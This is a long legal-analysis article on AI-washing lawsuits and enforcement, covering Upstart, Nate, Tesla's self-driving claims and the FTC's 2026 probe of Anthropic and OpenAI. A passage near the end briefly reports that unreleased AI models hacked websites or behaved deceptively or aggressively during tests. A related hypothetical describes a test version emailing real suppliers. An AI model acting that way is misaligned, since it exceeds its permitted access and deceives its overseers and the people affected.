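*3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (Law360, 2025), a review by the law firm Alston & Bird, examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss that came from 34 AI-related class actions filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Courts granted all nine motions in whole or in part, and the review concluded that AI cases were no more likely to survive than other securities suits.

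Shikowitz and colleagues, whose firm represents shareholders, write that AI-related suits settle more often and are dismissed less often than other securities suits. Both accounts could be accurate. The nine rulings include partial dismissals, and at least two of them, against General Motors and GigaCloud, let some claims continue. The review also leaves out suits filed before 2023, such as those against the lender Upstart and the home-buying company Opendoor, in which investors did better. Nine rulings are too few to establish a rate.

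Counts of these suits vary by source. Cornerstone Research, quoted by Shikowitz and colleagues, counted seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. In its review, Alston & Bird had counted 12 in the first half of 2025 and expected a record year, so filings seem to have slowed sharply in the second half. CRA (2026), an economic consulting firm, uses its own method and counts 87 between 2021 and March 2026.

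CRA also finds that claims under Section 11, which covers registration statements, are more common in AI-related suits than in other securities class actions. Section 11 helps investors because it does not require scienter. After Opendoor went public in December 2020, investors challenged what its offering documents said about its pricing algorithm. Christie and Manningham (2026), in *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation*, report that the documents presented the algorithm as more accurate than human agents and able to adjust quickly to a changing market. The investors alleged that it could not adjust and that Opendoor relied on people. The court found that they had adequately alleged the statements were false.

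### The words that survived

| Company | Words at issue | Could investors sue over them? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart | "ability to respond very dynamically to macroeconomic changes" | Yes | The complaint alleged that the model had no such advantage |
| GigaCloud | "complex AI software in [its] technology infrastructure" | Yes | Former employees described manual calculations |
| Cruise (General Motors) | "the human out of the loop" | Yes | The companies did not dispute that humans were involved |
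| Cruise (General Motors) | "fully driverless" | No | The companies had disclosed their use of remote operators |
| Cruise (General Motors) | "safer than a human driver" | No | The complaint did not compare the cars with human drivers |

Upstart uses an AI model to decide who should get a loan, and matches borrowers with banks and credit unions. It told investors that its model had a "significant advantage" over FICO scores, the standard American credit ratings, and could respond quickly to changes in the economy. Its business suffered after interest rates rose and pandemic stimulus payments ended. In September 2023 Judge Algenon Marbley let investors proceed over both claims. Upstart had compared its model with FICO scores specifically, which made "significant advantage" harder to dismiss as puffery. The judge treated the advantages as verifiable, and the complaint alleged that the model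 did not have them.

He also found some statements not actionable and dismissed the claims against Third Point, an early investor that had sold all its Upstart shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023). Willkie (2023), the law firm that defended Third Point, reports that the plaintiffs were seeking more than $2.2 billion.

Christie and Manningham, who also represent investors, write that Upstart's claims were "far from the truth". The court did not find that, because it was ruling on a motion to dismiss.

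Upstart faces a new suit with nearly the opposite complaint, that its model responded too much to economic signals rather than too little. In 2025 it reported third-quarter revenue of $277 million, just below its forecast of about $280 million, and cut its forecast for the year. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its newest model, Model 22, had "overreact[ed]" to signals about the economy. Investors have good evidence of the malfunction, since Upstart announced it. They still need facts showing that executives knew about it when they praised the model, because admitting a mistake later does not by itself make a company liable for fraud.

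GigaCloud runs an online marketplace and delivery network for bulky goods such as furniture. In January 2025, the New York court let investors sue over the company's claim to use "complex AI software". Former IT and supply chain employees had said that the company relied on manual calculations and needed 100 IT workers to maintain its system. The claim includes no number, but it describes software that either exists or does not. Law360's *In re GigaCloud Technology Inc Securities Litigation* reports that the investors asked the judge in September 2025 to approve a $2.75 million settlement.

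The Cruise ruling shows how much a company can gain by explaining its terms. "Fully driverless" and "the human out of the loop" could mean the same thing, but General Motors and Cruise had consistently explained that "driverless" meant only that the car had no safety driver, and had disclosed that remote operators might help. A reasonable investor could still take "the human out of the loop" to mean no human input at all.

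The investors' challenge to the claim "safer than a human driver" failed because their complaint described the cars as erratic but did not allege that human drivers were any better. That omission would not help a company facing the FTC. An advertiser that made the same claim to consumers would need evidence for it, just as DoNotPay needed evidence when it compared its software with a lawyer. Investors have to make the comparison themselves, although only the company has the full driving records.

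An investor suit can also survive when it concerns a claim about a person. Saldamando and Villegas describe a suit against DocGo, a medical services company whose chief executive had cited a degree he had not earned to present himself as a trustworthy steward of AI. The court found that this would matter to investors.

### Rulings in early 2026

In April 2026 a New Jersey federal judge dismissed a suit against Innodata, a data engineering company. Its investors alleged that it had rebranded itself several times, most recently as an AI company, without changing its underlying business. Mealey's (2026), a legal news service, reports that the complaint failed on falsity, scienter and loss causation. Shikowitz and colleagues note that the judge allowed the investors to rewrite the complaint.

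A January 2026 ruling for the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike shows that an investor suit can fail on scienter alone, though the case did not concern AI. According to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*, the judge found that investors had adequately alleged that two statements were false or misleading, but he dismissed the suit because the complaint did not support a strong inference that anyone had meant to deceive them.

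Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues, in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, conclude from other early 2026 decisions that "AI may change the facts, but it does not change the law." They find that suits continue only if investors identify verifiable statements about present conditions and internal facts from the same period that contradict them. Shikowitz and colleagues list another suit that was awaiting a ruling in May. Its defendant is Oddity, a beauty technology company, and investors rely on a short seller's claim that its AI was a basic questionnaire. (A short seller profits when a share price falls, so a judge may treat its research cautiously.)

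### Kulak v. On

Kevin Kulak avoided these obstacles by suing for ordinary fraud in Delaware, over a private company whose founders had pitched to him directly. He did not have to meet the PSLRA's pleading rules, and he could question the founders under oath before the judge decided whether his evidence was good enough.

Siblings Itzik and Keren-Or On founded Movado PT Technologies, which planned a phone app for people with muscle and joint problems. The app would use AI to analyze a user's movements and produce a rehabilitation plan. In June 2020 Keren-Or, the company's co-CEO, prepared a presentation for investors. Itzik, the president and chairman, reviewed it and sent it to Kulak. Kulak lent the company $100,000 that September and $150,000 in November. The loans were supposed to convert into shares but never did, and he never got the money back. The founders shut the company in March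 2022, and Kulak sued in January 2023.

The presentation described the app in the present tense. McCormick (2026), in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*, compared this description with Keren-Or's deposition testimony.

| What the presentation told investors | What Keren-Or said under oath |
|---|---|
| Movado "provides employers with an autonomous therapeutic platform" | The platform was a "vision" |
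| The app measures users' physical attributes and delivers personalized plans | "not actually", "very partially" and "work in progress" |
| "Autonomous care via mobile-phone" | "we couldn't do it in a mobile phone" |

She also admitted that Movado had no working product at the time. On April 24, 2026, McCormick granted Kulak summary judgment on his fraud claim, finding that he had proved all five elements of fraud under Delaware law:

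1. **A false statement.** The presentation described capabilities that did not exist.
2. **Knowledge or reckless indifference.** Keren-Or knew that the product did not work. Itzik was at least reckless, because he had reviewed the presentation and sent it out without knowing whether the technology worked.
3. **An intention to make the plaintiff act.** The file name included "investor deck" and the cover page read "Series A", the usual name for a startup's first large funding round.
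4. **Justifiable reliance.** Kulak swore that he had invested because of the statements about the technology. They concerned the central functions of the company's only product.
5. **Damage.** He had lost $250,000.

On the second point, Itzik argued that management had supplied the information and that he was "not a technical person". McCormick answered that a reasonable person would at least find out whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions of dollars. She was stricter than the English judge in *Veranova*, who found that an executive isn't reckless if he trusts a proper disclosure process. But Itzik had not described any process he trusted, and he had invoked his right against self-incrimination 18 times when asked whether the technology worked.

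The finding of recklessness is the least secure part of the ruling. Under the definition McCormick quoted, a reckless person must be aware of a serious risk and consciously disregard it. But she mostly discusses what a reasonable president would have known, which is closer to a test for carelessness. Another court might want more evidence that Itzik suspected the truth.

The Ons also argued that Kulak was complaining about forward-looking statements. McCormick rejected this because the presentation described what the app does in the present tense and never said the technology was unfinished. The argument is appealing because startups raise money to build things that do not exist yet, but the federal safe harbor did not apply because Movado was a private company. The Ons also argued that Kulak had investigated the company for six months, but this failed because he did so in 2022, after he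 had lent the money.

Bloomberg Law interpreted the decision as a warning that Delaware courts will not always treat AI washing as puffery. That is a fair prediction, but McCormick's fraud analysis does not discuss puffery. The Ons argued that their claims were about the future, not that they were too vague for anyone to believe, and she answered the argument they made. The decision therefore gives founders little guidance on words like "revolutionary," but a great deal on describing planned features in the present tense, such as writing "the app monitors" instead of "the app will monitor."

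The case was also unusually one-sided. The Ons' lawyers withdrew in March 2024, and the siblings then represented themselves. They offered no evidence to dispute Kulak's account of why he had invested. A lawyer might have argued that nobody should expect a finished product from a company that the siblings formed only in July 2020, a month after the date of the presentation. They had also failed to preserve evidence, deleting the email accounts of every employee except Keren-Or, and described their old phones as "lost" or "broken". McCormick postponed a decision on sanctions and left for trial Kulak's separate claim that the Ons had breached their duties to shareholders.

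Even so, a founder sued by an investor can expect the same two questions about what the presentation said the product did on that date and what the product actually did. Few public shareholders get to ask an executive the second question under oath.

### Nate and the "automation rate"

The SEC and federal prosecutors have more ways than a shareholder to obtain that evidence, including demanding documents during an investigation, before they accuse anyone.

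The SEC's first AI-washing cases settled. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 over claims about AI that they did not have. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reports that neither firm admitted or denied the findings. In another case, the SEC alleged that Kubient had no data to support the statement in its stock offering documents that its AI caught about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, which prosecutors described as accounting fraud, and received a sentence of a year and a day. Neither the settlements nor the guilty plea produced a ruling on how a court should judge a disputed claim about what an AI system can do.

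In April 2025, the SEC and prosecutors in New York brought parallel cases against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate. Nate's app let people buy from any online store with one tap, and Saniger told investors that AI completed the purchases. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center were completing them by hand. Saniger allegedly hid the company's automation figures from most of its employees and called the data a "trade secret".

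The SEC's complaint describes how the claims changed from one funding round to the next.

| Date | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Saniger tells an investor that automation succeeds 93% to 97% of the time |
| March and April 2020 | Two investors put in $4 million each |
| Spring 2021 | A new presentation says that Nate's "neural networks understand HTML" and shop as people do |
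| June 11, 2021 | An employee tells Saniger that the automation rate is "essentially zero" |
| June 2021 | Nate completes a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sells $3 million of his own shares |
| Fall 2021 | Software bots begin to complete a significant share of purchases |

Nate's demonstrations were also hard for investors to see through. When investors tried the app, the purchase went through because engineers stood by to complete the order if necessary. Saniger allegedly gave his staff a list of "VIP" investors so that workers would handle their later orders quickly. Waste Management accused SAP of showing it a mock-up, but Nate's investors received real goods, so to test the claim they would have had to find out whether software or a person had placed the order.

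Nate began using bots after the second funding round, but that does not make the earlier statements true. Saniger had told investors that bots crash whenever a store changes its website, and had presented Nate's AI as better. In June 2022, The Information questioned whether Nate really used AI. The company could not raise more money and closed in January 2023. Investors had put in more than $42 million and lost nearly all of it.

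To convict Saniger, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he meant to defraud investors. The SEC has a lower burden of proof, and one of its claims covers negligent misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so it could win its case even if the criminal jury acquits him.

Saniger's answer about the 93% to 97% figure is likely to be important. The investor had asked about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved", and Saniger qualified his reply in two ways. It covered only "the automation piece", and it was "assuming we had a user base that fairly represents the entire world". He might argue that he was giving a hypothetical estimate of the software's performance, not a count of completed orders. But the question was about "today", and he added that success was above 99% for the company's actual target customers. If nearly every order needed a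 human, as the SEC alleges, it is hard to find a definition of success that would make either figure true.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel called his the first AI-disclosure case to head toward trial instead of a settlement. Pretrial motions were due in September, and a conference was set for November 5. The two charges, securities fraud and wire fraud, each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years.

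## Tesla: the same words before investors, regulators, buyers and a jury

Both cases against Nate's founder concern what he told investors. Tesla, the electric carmaker run by Elon Musk, has had to defend its statements about self-driving against investors, a state regulator, car buyers and the victims of a fatal crash.

The statements concern two driver-assistance products. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), an optional extra, also responds to stop signs and traffic lights and steers on city streets. Both needed an attentive driver during the years these cases cover.

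| Who brought the case | Words at issue | What they had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Musk's statements about safety, capability and timing, such as "capable of zero intervention drives" | A false statement and a strong inference of scienter | Dismissed; an appeals court agreed in December 2025 |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a promise of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | Misleading advertising | Violation found in December 2025; Tesla changed its marketing and sued to overturn the decision |
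| Buyers of FSD | Every car has "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" | To sue as a group, that practically all of them saw the statement | Group status lost in October 2026; the suit continues |
| A crash victim and another victim's family | No single sentence; the name and Musk's praise were part of the argument | A defect in Autopilot that helped cause the crash | $243 million verdict in August 2025; Tesla is contesting it |

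### The investors

Shareholders alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled them about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A California federal judge dismissed the suit, *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, in 2024. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a short ruling that does not set a precedent.

The investors took Musk's safety claims to mean that the cars drove more safely than people do. The court noted that Tesla had said its technology needed "a fully attentive driver". In that context, it read Musk as saying that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it. The investors' figures on how often drivers had to intervene did not disprove that.

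They also read "capable of zero intervention drives" as a claim that the cars were already fully autonomous. The court rejected this reading because Musk had said that he still had to intervene. A narrower reading, that the system completed some drives without help, would have been easier to check, but Tesla's driving logs might well have proved it true.

The remaining statements were about when full autonomy would arrive. At least four of the eight were opinions, and the investors could not show that Musk didn't believe his own dates. Tesla had told California regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Sky could take EDS's date as a sign that someone had done the planning, but Musk's dates came with repeated warnings that the technology was complex and might take longer.

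Those warnings also weakened the investors' case on scienter. Musk described himself as deeply involved in the engineering, but the investors could not identify anything he had learned from that work that contradicted his statements. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that shareholders estimated he received about $39.4 billion from selling Tesla stock in the period. The appeals court noted that he had sold after bad news about the technology came out, and that he needed cash to buy Twitter. It did not decide whether an earlier settlement with the SEC had disqualified Tesla from the safe harbor for forecasts, since the claims failed anyway.

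The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). Other investors have since sued over Tesla's self-driving claims. In April 2026 Tesla asked for that suit to be dismissed too, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

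### The regulator

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state. State law forbids them to advertise with statements that they know, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. In November 2023 the DMV accused Tesla of making such statements on its website since May 2021.

Tesla tried to have the California DMV's false advertising case thrown out in June 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), its lawyers argued that numerous disclosures told drivers to supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates. Administrative law judge Juliet Cox decided that the DMV should have the chance to present its evidence.

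After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the administrative judge's proposed decision found both product names misleading and recommended suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the agency had adopted those findings but reduced the penalty. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for a month. Its central point was that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when Tesla ran the advertisements or at the time of the decision.

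Tesla had already renamed its package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend either of Tesla's licenses (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

Four days before that announcement, Tesla sued the DMV to reverse the decision. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla argues the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. Competitors often need such proof under the Lanham Act, but the FTC and similar agencies generally don't. Tesla is therefore trying to hold the DMV to a stricter standard, and a win on this argument would help other companies with suggestive product names.

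### The buyers

In early 2017 Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and FSD on a new Model S. He said he had relied on a statement on Tesla's website that all its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, at a level of safety well above a human driver's. He said he had also relied on Musk's statement that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch".

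LoSavio had better evidence about the hardware than most people who sue over a capability claim. On a 2024 earnings call, Musk told investors "we're going to have to upgrade people's hardware 3 computer" for those who had bought FSD, and LoSavio's car had an older version than that. Tesla had also said that the self-driving features depended on testing and regulatory approval, but LoSavio presented evidence that the company had never applied for the California approval it would need.

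Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $8,000, so the case depended on whether buyers could sue together. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved two classes of California FSD buyers seeking money in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). One covered people who bought FSD from October 20, 2016 to May 19, 2017, before Tesla introduced an agreement to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The other covered people who bought it from then until July 2024 and had opted out of that agreement. A third class, made up of members of the first two who might buy FSD again, sought a court order about Tesla's conduct.

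California's consumer laws cover statements that would mislead a reasonable consumer and matter to the decision to buy. A court can infer that everyone in a class relied on such a statement if the class shows that practically all of them saw it. This is easy to show for a claim printed on a cereal box but harder for one on a web page, as Tesla's was.

Lin thought this was close enough to a label because Tesla doesn't run traditional advertising or sell through independent dealers. The Autopilot page was the main place where it explained FSD, and people spending thousands of dollars would presumably read the explanation. Tesla replied that more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000, or one in 800, opened the Autopilot page. Lin saw that this was the wrong comparison, because the figures could have been the same even if 5,000 people had bought FSD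 that month and all of them had read the page. Neither side knew what share of FSD buyers had opened the page, which would have settled the matter.

The judge refused to approve a class for Musk's claim about a Los Angeles to New York drive. He had made the claim four times, and one of his tweets about it drew only about 300 reactions. She also left out people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because Tesla did not market that package as full self-driving. LoSavio had already lost a claim about a Tesla video in which a car drives itself. He alleged that the car drove badly, but it was in fact driving itself, and the video gave no date for full autonomy.

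On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed all three class orders. Buyers could order FSD without opening the Autopilot page, so the plaintiffs could not show that everyone in the class had seen the statement (Ehsan, *Tesla Just Won in Court*, 2026). The three judges did not consider whether the statement was true (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

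Lin's inference seems right for most buyers. The appeals court was right that some may have bought FSD after a test drive or on a friend's advice, and it is hard to separate them from the others in a class action. The result is still uncomfortable, because a company that makes a specific claim on an optional page can face mostly individual suits, while the same claim on a box would expose it to a class action. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, and the plaintiffs could propose a narrower class of buyers who can show they saw the statement. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the plaintiffs have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard.

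### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in Miami, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They claimed that Autopilot was defective, so the jury did not have to find that Tesla had said anything false. Tesla's statements still mattered because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's praise of the system encouraged drivers to trust it too much. A company that leads drivers to believe the car can drive itself should expect some of them to look away, and a system that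 lets them do so is more dangerous.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the verdict against Tesla included $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two amounts are Tesla's share of about $129 million in compensation. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

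Nobody can tell how much the word "Autopilot" influenced the jury. Tesla told Judge Beth Bloom that she should not have let the jury hear about other crashes. It also argued that a reckless driver's crash did not show that Tesla had a "reckless disregard for human life", according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on CarComplaints.com. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

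In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to cancel the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argue that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Three times Tesla's share of the compensation is about $128 million, which would cut the total to about $170 million. But three times the full $129 million in compensation is $387 million, well above what the jury awarded, so the appeal may depend on which figure the court triples.

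### Who had to prove what

No two courts have disagreed about whether the same sentence was true. The investors lost because their complaint did not show what Musk knew, and they lost before Tesla had to hand over its documents. The DMV had to show only that the advertising was misleading and that Tesla should have known it. LoSavio can still pursue his own claim, but the Ninth Circuit rejected his method of proving the claims of thousands of other people. In the Florida case, neither victim had to have believed anything Tesla said, because they were standing at the roadside and the danger came from what a driver believed.

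The type of statement also mattered. The investors relied partly on Musk's forecasts, whereas LoSavio's strongest claim was about the equipment already in the car. Even so, it may take years to find out that a statement about equipment is false.

This is why Tesla's defenses do not carry over easily from one case to another. Its lawyers told the DMV that "capability" meant what the cars would do after software updates. But updates can make a car self-driving only if its hardware is good enough, and LoSavio disputes that it is. The warning that drivers must be fully attentive helped Tesla against its investors, but before the Florida jury it raised the question of why the system kept working for a driver who was searching the floor for his phone.

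### Can a product name be a false statement?

Some product names, such as Jaguar, are only labels, but others describe what the product does. Suppose the company in the earlier examples renames its invoice software "Touch-Free Invoicing", although a clerk still has to check every invoice. A reasonable buyer would take the name to mean that no clerk is needed, and could test that claim by running the software without one.

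"Full Self-Driving", like "Touch-Free Invoicing", literally describes a capability. "Autopilot" is harder to judge because it is a metaphor. Pilots have to keep monitoring an aircraft that is on autopilot, so people who know this may take the name to mean that the system helps the driver but doesn't replace them. Most car buyers aren't pilots, though, and the DMV found "Autopilot" misleading too.

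At least one court was willing to treat the name Autopilot as a possible misrepresentation in a fraud case. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck on a California highway, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the family's claim that Tesla had concealed the risks, but let their fraud claim over the name and Musk's public statements proceed. He reportedly called the name misleading, but the family still had to prove the claim at trial. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, before a jury could consider it.

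Consistent explanation can narrow the meaning of a strong term, as it did for Cruise's "fully driverless", but it works best with an audience that reads the explanations. A product name also appears without the explanation in headlines, on social media and in conversation. Putting the qualification into the name, as in "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", mostly solves this problem, although the two parts of that name are in tension. In October 2026, according to a headline in Claims Journal, Tesla dropped the "Self-Driving" branding to satisfy regulators in Europe.

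### Does the manual cure the name?

Tesla told its customers in manuals, contracts and other documents that its technology assisted drivers and did not replace them. How much these disclaimers help Tesla depends on who was supposed to read them and when, and on whether they address the claim at issue.

Courts expect investors to weigh everything a company has published, so a warning in one document can change the meaning of a boast in another. The appeals court read Musk's safety claims together with the statement about attentive drivers, and treated Tesla's warnings about delay as evidence of good faith.

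Advertising is judged by its overall impression. Drivers usually open the manual after buying the car, so a warning there comes too late to affect the purchase. A warning on the website comes earlier but can still fail if it contradicts the headline, as Apple's footnote did under "Available Now". Tesla cited its disclosures in its defense at the DMV, and the agency still found both names misleading.

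Lin also examined the wording of the disclaimers. The manuals described what the car could do at present, so they did not contradict a claim that its hardware would be enough for self-driving later. The notice about testing and regulatory approval did not contradict that claim either, because a buyer could believe that the hardware was ready and that only regulators stood in the way. Lin thought the notice might even have lulled buyers into blaming regulators for the delay, so that they did not sue in time. The Ninth Circuit reversed her class orders because of who had seen the hardware statement, and its reported reasons do not address this analysis.

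A manual is most useful to Tesla in a crash case, because it tells the driver directly what not to do. Its warnings may partly explain why the Florida jury put two thirds of the blame on McGee. But a warning does not make a defective system safe, and Benavides and Angulo had no chance to read it.

"Touch-Free Invoicing" would raise the same questions. A customer whose staff had studied the manual before signing would struggle to argue that the name misled them. The FTC could still object to the advertisement that first attracted the customer. A supplier whose bill went unpaid because nobody checked the software's work would not care what the customer had read.

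## Anthropic, OpenAI and the law on frontier evaluation reports

Tesla has been defending its statements about self-driving for years. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, began to face similar scrutiny in 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish long reports on their models' capabilities and safety. No court appears to have decided whether a statement in one of these reports was false, but several laws now cover the reports.

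| Law | Statements it covers | Who can act | Defense | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Any material claim to customers | The FTC | Good evidence for the claim | Usually none for a first offense |
| Securities Act, section 11 | The registration statement for a share offering | Buyers of the shares | None for the company if the error is material, except that other causes explain the loss | Up to the offering price |
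| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety rules | The state attorney general | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | The state attorney general | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The FTC's inquiry

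On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, which are demands for evidence that often come before a lawsuit. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, in a probe it had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

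The inquiry followed a series of disclosures that unreleased models had hacked websites, or behaved deceptively or aggressively, during tests. To prove deception, the FTC needs a statement to compare with the incident records, because a failed test isn't itself a deceptive claim, however careless the company was. That is probably why it asked for marketing materials. Suppose the invoice software company advertises that it tests every new version "in a sealed environment", but its records show that a test version emailed payment demands to real suppliers. The FTC could then bring the kind of case it brought against Workado, without proving that anyone at the company meant to mislead.

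The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if a company has made no statement. It must show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The inquiry could therefore lead to a case about safeguards with little bearing on capability claims, or to no case.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) suggests that the focus on Anthropic bears out the company's warning that it would attract disproportionate government scrutiny. That is hard to judge, since OpenAI also received a subpoena and the FTC has not named the other recipients. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

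On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit may produce a ruling on a frontier company's safety claims before the FTC's inquiry does.

### An implied promise of accuracy

Workado had published a number, but in July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory under which a chatbot company could be liable without publishing one. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) starts from how AI companies market their products. *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, summarizes the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give users what they ask for as accurately as the technology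 allows, and users reasonably believe this. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal may therefore be deceiving them.

The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to change its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". The same reasoning would cover commercial motives. If the invoice company secretly trained its software to approve bills from suppliers that paid it a commission, it would have deceived customers even if it had never advertised an accuracy figure. An ordinary misreading would not be deceptive, though a false claim about how often misreadings happen could be.

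A company may steer its system if it discloses this prominently. The advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reads the proposal as ruling out a disclaimer in the terms of service and requiring a more visible and persistent notice the further the system departs from what users expect.

The proposal also has a political purpose. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain how its law applies to states that require changes to truthful AI output. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's AI law "appears to coerce companies" into altering output to serve the state's ideological objectives. The two commissioners then in office, both Republicans, approved the request for comments.

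Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI initiatives mostly concerned claims about what products could do. Opponents emphasized that the proposal differs in this respect.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that filed joint comments, argue that no neutral version of a chatbot exists for a developer to distort. After its first stage of training, in which it learns patterns from a vast amount of text, a model is not very useful. Developers train it further to answer questions, adopt a manner and prefer some answers to others, and each step involves human judgment. The groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that classifies medical images, where someone knows the right answer, but they think the word becomes incoherent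 when applied to a chatbot's behavior as a whole.

The groups also argue that the First Amendment protects AI developers' choices in the same way it protects newspapers' editorial choices. They say Americans would call it censorship if an agency announced that newspapers promise readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a disclaimer. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urges the FTC to withdraw the statement and concentrate on protecting consumers.

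The groups' most damaging point for the FTC is that it requires advertisers to substantiate their claims but cites no survey, study or complaint data for its own claim about what consumers expect. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI advertising its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic describing Claude as trained "to be safe, accurate, and secure". The groups observe that these are different promises. The FTC doesn't always need a survey to find an implied claim, but it normally finds the claim in a particular advertisement, not in the marketing of a whole industry.

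The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which studies the economic effects of regulation, has a narrower objection. It says the FTC needs a concrete and material misrepresentation, and doubts that the companies have made one. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic warns in its terms that answers may be materially wrong even when they look right. ICLE thinks a court might dismiss the description of Grok as "truth-seeking" as puffery.

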